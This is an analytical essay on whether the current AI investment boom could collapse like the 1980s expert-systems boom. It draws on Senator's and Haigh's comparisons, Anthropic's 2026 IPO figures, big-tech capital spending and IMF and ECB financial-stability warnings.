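The combined chances use the original 70% and 10%, though each model's forecast would probably change too. It is harder to tell whether a model that predicts software tasks well also predicts human-level AI well. Someone might reasonably apply the whole change to a forecast about automated programmers but only part of it to a forecast about every desk job, because success with software is weaker evidence about work where nobody can quickly check the answer.

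## How far the present boom resembles the earlier ones

A forecaster can learn from an earlier collapse only if its causes could also end the present boom. The table compares the booms on those causes. Most of the evidence about the earlier booms comes from expert systems.

| | Earlier booms | Present boom | How alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government agencies, joined by companies in the 1980s | Large technology companies, their lenders and their shareholders | Different payers, but again only a few of them |
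| Whether customers pay for results | A few saved a lot, while many bought before they knew what they would gain | Customers spend tens of billions of dollars a year, but most firms report no effect on earnings | Partly alike |
| Breadth of use | Each program did one narrow job | One model does many jobs for millions of people | Very different |
| Cost of upkeep | Each customer paid specialists to revise its own rules | The developer updates one model for everyone, but every use costs computing power | Different |
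| Unusual inputs | Absurd mistakes outside the rules | Fewer absurd mistakes, but harder ones to notice | Partly alike |
| Special hardware | Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars a year | AI chips and data centres, worth hundreds of billions | Alike, and far larger |
| Promises and delivery | Programs that would match human experts | Human-level AI, and enough revenue to pay for the data centres | Alike |

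The present boom resembles the one in the 1980s mostly in its financing and differs mostly in its product. The 1980s are therefore a better guide to whether investors will lose money than to whether AI will keep improving.

### Senator's comparison with expert systems

Ted Senator, an independent consultant, compared the two booms in *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a paper for the 2026 conference of the association that held the 1984 panel. He asked what happens to an AI technique once people understand its limits, and set aside the arguments over whether language models can reason or lead to AGI.

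He first measured how widely researchers adopted each technique. The conference's proceedings had one paper with "large language model" or "LLM" in its title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At the first conference, in 1980, eight titles mentioned experts or expert systems. The conference is now much larger, so the raw numbers exaggerate the difference, but researchers have clearly moved to language models very fast. They also left expert systems fairly quickly. Six of the 30 papers on working applications in 1989 had "expert" in the title, compared with one of 17 in 1995.

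Senator regards language models as another way to capture human knowledge, using unchecked text from the internet where expert systems used rules from experts. Both need special hardware. He thinks people in the expert-systems boom often started with the technology and then looked for a problem, and he cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

The biggest difference he finds is scale. Estimates put investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985, or roughly $3 billion in today's money. Stanford's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, though that total includes company takeovers. By then 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function. Manufacturers made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, while today's AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies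 and work alongside ordinary computers. Another difference, less favourable to language models, is that people could read an expert system's rules but can hardly examine the billions of numbers inside a language model.

Senator proposes three ways a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment:** Expectations fail, funding dries up, pilot projects close, and researchers avoid the term "AI". He thinks this is what happened to expert systems.
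- **Realism:** The boom deflates slowly, and the technology becomes a useful part of larger systems.
- **Explosion:** The technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. His example is the internet.

These endings can overlap, as his own examples show. Dot-com investors were disillusioned, but the internet still went on to transform the world. Expert systems disappointed almost everyone, but database companies such as Oracle added rule processing to their products, which looks much like realism. The list works better if a forecaster chooses an ending for investment and for the technology separately.

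He also describes three possible futures for AI. Developers might reach AGI by building ever larger models, which he can't rule out. They might race to release systems without understanding the risks and cause a disaster, after which governments would regulate harshly and funding would disappear. Or people might learn what the models can and can't do, and the bubble would deflate slowly while researchers moved on to new ideas, such as combining neural networks with symbolic AI. He thinks and hopes that the last is far more likely, but gives no probabilities.

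He wrote shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and he mentions the scepticism about AGI that followed. Most of the growth in time horizons described above has come since then, so his first future deserves more weight now than he gave it. His second future, in which the boom ends with AI doing serious harm, has no precedent in AI's history, so a forecaster who counts only past winters would miss it.

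### Customers and revenue

Haigh compared the same periods in his 2025 column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM). AI in the twentieth century was mostly academic, depended on government money and was rarely used outside the laboratory. Today's AI is mostly commercial, depends on investors and runs on the platforms of the biggest technology companies. When Haigh studied computer science in the early 1990s, the database methods he learned were small-scale versions of methods that worked on real problems, but the AI methods would have failed in serious use. Since the 2010s, programmers have been able to add neural networks to their products with only a vague idea of how they work.

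Haigh's list of similarities is shorter. Both kinds of AI attracted enormous hype and needed the fastest computers available. In both periods, people applied the name "AI" to an arbitrary collection of technologies. Neural network researchers mostly called their work machine learning until fairly recently, and he thinks they returned to "AI" because films and novels had made the name exciting. If they had kept calling it machine learning, fewer people would now put language models and expert systems in the same reference class.

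The best evidence about paying customers comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026), which implies about $16.9 billion in the third quarter.

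| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 145% | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $16.9 billion | 46% | Loss of $0.6 billion |

The second-quarter figures come from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), and the third-quarter loss from Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, gives a profit margin of 11% for the same quarter on an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs. Mint also puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month. Annualised revenue scales recent revenue up to a full year, so Anthropic hasn't earned that amount yet.

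In one quarter, then, a single AI company took in more than five times what investors put into expert systems in all of 1985, adjusted for inflation. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Among consumers, Google's Gemini reached a billion users that autumn, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

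Changes in existing customers' spending are more informative than the number of customers, because many companies bought expert systems once and then gave up on them. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900, even after counting those who had left. Companies don't usually increase their spending ninefold after a year of disappointing results. Some may still be experimenting, though, and many started from small amounts.

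The revenue could also fall faster than one might expect. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for computing power it has ordered, while its customers can leave at any time. Those customers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have all invested in the company.

### Whether AI pays off for its users

Senator argues that expert systems failed partly because many of them, however well they worked, solved a problem that was only a small part of somebody's job. If diagnosis takes a tenth of a doctor's day, even a perfect program that does it instantly lets the doctor see only about 11% more patients. Hospitals were unlikely to reorganise for so small a gain.

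Something similar may be happening in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised the number of software releases. Suppose writing code is 30% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is design, testing and deciding what to build. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the whole job still takes 80% as long as before, so a team can release only 25% more. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the gain in coding speed. Releases would rise further if AI also took over testing and design, which expert systems could never have done.

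Surveys of companies are no more encouraging. The share of firms telling the consulting company McKinsey that AI had affected their earnings stayed at 37%. Haigh wrote that few if any companies had demonstrated major cost savings from generative AI, and he believed investors were paying for the hope of AGI rather than for proven results.

Customers could have spent nine times as much on AI even though most firms report no effect on earnings, because the bills are still small for large companies. Of the 11,900 customers that paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, only about 1,900 paid $1 million or more. For a company that earns $1 billion a year, a $1 million tool that returns five times its cost raises earnings by 0.4%, which a survey respondent would be unlikely to notice. McKinsey's 37% is therefore weak evidence that AI is failing its users.

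It is stronger evidence that users aren't ready to pay what investors hope for. According to ServerNews' *МВФ* (2026), the consulting company Bain estimated that the AI industry would need $6 trillion of revenue a year by 2031 to pay for the infrastructure needed to meet expected demand. That is about 74 times the revenue Anthropic had in October. Bills of that size would be obvious in customers' accounts, and customers would pay them only if the benefits were obvious there too.

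### Upkeep and unusual inputs

Each company had to maintain its own expert system, whereas an AI developer improves one model and supplies it to every customer. In this respect a language model is more like a relational database than an expert system. Customers still have to connect the model to their records and change how people work, and pilot projects can fail at that stage however good the model is.

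Language models have a running cost that expert systems hardly had, since every answer uses computing power. Expert systems tended to become more expensive to maintain as they grew, whereas Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55%, or $8.95 billion, in the first half of 2026. But some research spending is also maintenance, because a developer that stops training new models will soon lose customers to one that doesn't.

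Expert systems were also brittle, and Haigh tested whether ChatGPT had the same weakness. He used the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The host then opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3, which ChatGPT explained correctly. Haigh then wrote six versions of the problem, each with a word or two changed so that swapping would no longer help, and ChatGPT recommended swapping every time. In one version, the host had already revealed the car. In another, there were only two doors, so a contestant who swapped would give up a guaranteed car for a goat.

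Haigh concluded from his puzzles that ChatGPT was reproducing a familiar answer without following the logic. That was probably true of the ChatGPT of 2024, but GPT-6 Astra has since solved research-level mathematics problems that no earlier model had solved and whose answers can't have been in its training text. Haigh's puzzles are now poor evidence of what the best models can't do.

Unusual inputs still cause problems in ordinary work. None of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own office tasks met the standard it expects of an employee. Language models' errors can also be harder to notice than those of expert systems. An expert system can list the rules behind a strange recommendation, but a language model answers fluently whether or not it is right, and its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Customers may therefore think a model is working well, then cut back suddenly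 when they discover its errors.

### Where the money comes from

The expert-systems boom relied on "a flood of public money", as Haigh writes in another column for Communications of the ACM. Most of today's money comes from companies that earn large profits from advertising, cloud computing and software, so no single government office could end the present boom the way DARPA helped end the last one.

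Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, which was 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates. Their plans for the full year came to $720–740 billion. That is about 2% of the size of the American economy, while the $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985 was about 0.02%. (Both comparisons are rough, since some of the recent spending is abroad or has little to do with AI.)

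Until recently the companies could pay for this out of their own income. In 22 years on the stock market, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had never had a quarter of negative free cash flow, in which it invested more cash than its operations brought in. It then had two in a row, with shortfalls of $5.9 billion and $9.07 billion, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that it borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares. Microsoft is in a stronger position, with free cash flow of $18.6 billion, although that was 27% less than a year before.

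The companies are also borrowing in ways that are harder to see. The European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that big technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the bank's latest stability review. That is more than five years of the four companies' capital spending at the 2026 rate. The ECB also noted that many of the debts will outlast the chips they pay for. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, a six-year-old chip will compete with new ones that offer eight times as much for the same money, and its owner may still be repaying the debt on it.

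Suppliers finance some of their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid for any AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals made since 2023 and found about $300 billion of share investment and $650 billion of debt, tied to about $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to Playtech's *FMI avertizează că bula inteligenței artificiale ar putea provoca o criză economică* (2026). These deals make it difficult to tell how much demand would remain without them, though they don't prove that demand is false, since a supplier may invest because its customer is growing quickly.

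Anthropic's commitments show how much growth these arrangements depend on. According to a New York Times tally, it has agreed to buy up to $807 billion of computing power, chips and data-centre capacity over about ten years, though some of the agreements are conditional. Spread evenly, that is about $81 billion a year, the same as its annualised revenue in October. If computing stayed at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $147 billion a year to cover it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one agreement alone, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which Anthropic expected in December. That is about $37 billion a year, almost half of October's annualised revenue.

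### Warnings and market events since October

Several institutions responsible for financial stability warned about AI within a few weeks of one another. On October 13 the IMF said that a fall in AI shares could spread through the world economy, and that the biggest data-centre companies now accounted for 10% of new investment-grade bonds worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, said share prices depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The US Federal Reserve's policy committee raised similar concerns, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

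The IMF and the ECB have warned about the risks of the AI boom without predicting a crash. According to UA.News' *The IMF has warned of the risk of an AI bubble* (2026), the IMF didn't call a collapse inevitable or deny that AI would be useful. The ECB compared the rapid move to borrowing with the dot-com and American housing bubbles, but didn't call AI a bubble. Their job is to describe what could go wrong, so their warnings are weak evidence about timing. For example, Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. The Nasdaq then nearly quadrupled before it peaked in March 2000.

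| Event in 2026 | What it shows about a funding collapse | What it leaves open about capability |
|---|---|---|
| October 13: IMF warning | Borrowing could turn a fall in share prices into forced selling | Whether AI will keep improving, since the IMF was assessing markets |
| October 28: Alphabet's results, after which its shares fell more than 10% | Shareholders have begun to object to the cost of building data centres | Whether the new data centres will produce better models |
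| Late October: Microsoft cuts its spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion | Almost nothing, because the cause was late delivery of computing capacity from other companies | How much a shortage of capacity is slowing research |
| November 18: ECB warning | Losses could spread from shares to bonds | Whether cheaper models, one of the triggers it names, will also be better ones |
| November 19: Anthropic sells shares to the public | Investors would still pay for AI during a sell-off | Whether Anthropic can build what its share price assumes |

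Anthropic's share sale initially raised $81.3 billion, with an option for its bankers to sell up to $12.2 billion more. Suppliers and investors including Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and AMD put in a further $26 billion. A month earlier, some unnamed current and prospective investors had reportedly cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The company ended its first day of trading worth nearly $1.8 trillion.

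Large share sales have often come near the top of a market, so the sale does not prove that the boom is healthy. The ECB estimated that companies would raise about $212 billion from new listings in the United States in 2026, compared with $44 billion in 2025. The 2026 total was on course to pass the dot-com peak relative to the size of the economy. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) notes the bank's concern that such a wave could signal late-stage exuberance. Other companies were raising money in the same weeks. Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion of new shares, and SpaceX arranged a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers.

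AI shares could crash because capable models became cheaper, which would help AI progress. The IMF saw growing evidence that capable AI may need less investment than people thought, and the ECB worried that cheaper models could undercut the market leaders. The market for Lisp machines collapsed for much the same reason. If this happened again, companies that had borrowed to build data centres would suffer, but researchers could do more with each dollar. A forecaster who sees AI shares fall should therefore find out why before changing a timeline. If the cause was cheap, capable models, that might justify an earlier date for human-level AI, but if customers left because the models were unreliable, that would justify a later one.

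### Whether size protects the boom

Some people think AI has become too big for another winter. It has far more customers than expert systems had, and its main backers have other profitable businesses. Others think its size would make a collapse worse, because each year's spending has to earn a return and more of that money is now borrowed. Both can be right, because a collapse could be unlikely and still do more damage if it happened.

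A shortage of outside money couldn't by itself cause a funding collapse at the largest data-centre companies, because their own operations would cover most of their projected spending. Bank of America estimated that these companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Without any new money from lenders or shareholders, they could still spend about $1,000 billion, which is 14% less than the estimate but well above what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026.

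Their managers would have to choose to spend less, and they probably would if customers stopped buying. The calculation also leaves out the companies' dependence on one another. Cloud companies get part of their income from AI developers that are spending investors' money. If those developers had to cancel orders, the cloud companies would lose revenue just as their borrowing became more expensive. The $1.4 trillion of promised revenue in the IMF's sample suggests how far such losses could spread.

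If investors lost interest, the leading developers would be in a better position than the start-ups of the 1980s. On thezvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it sold shares. The sale and the private investment added up to $107 billion, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. The two sums together would cover about six years of computing at the nearly $10 billion a quarter that Anthropic was spending in the autumn, even with no revenue. The money wouldn't last that long, because Anthropic's commitments rise steeply, but the company could keep doing research for some time after investment stopped. Smaller companies and academic researchers would have no such reserves, and in the 1990s outsiders like them kept neural network research going.

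The size of the present boom makes a collapse more dangerous for people outside the industry. The expert-systems industry was so small that most people never noticed its failure. AI investment is now large enough that a sharp fall could cause or deepen a recession, which would leave customers with less to spend on AI. An IMF official said that a correction in the AI market "will affect the real economy".

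Earlier booms suggest that investors could lose money even if AI succeeds. Haigh points out that railways transformed the United States, but European investors financed far too many of them, and J.P. Morgan made his fortune by buying struggling lines cheaply in the 1880s. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. When Haigh wrote, its sales and profits were higher than in 2000, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable companies.

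Spending could also remain high after a collapse. If the four companies' capital spending fell by half from its 2026 level, the drop would meet Grunewald's definition of a winter and shareholders would lose a lot of money, but the companies would still be spending about $365 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024, when AI developers were making rapid progress.
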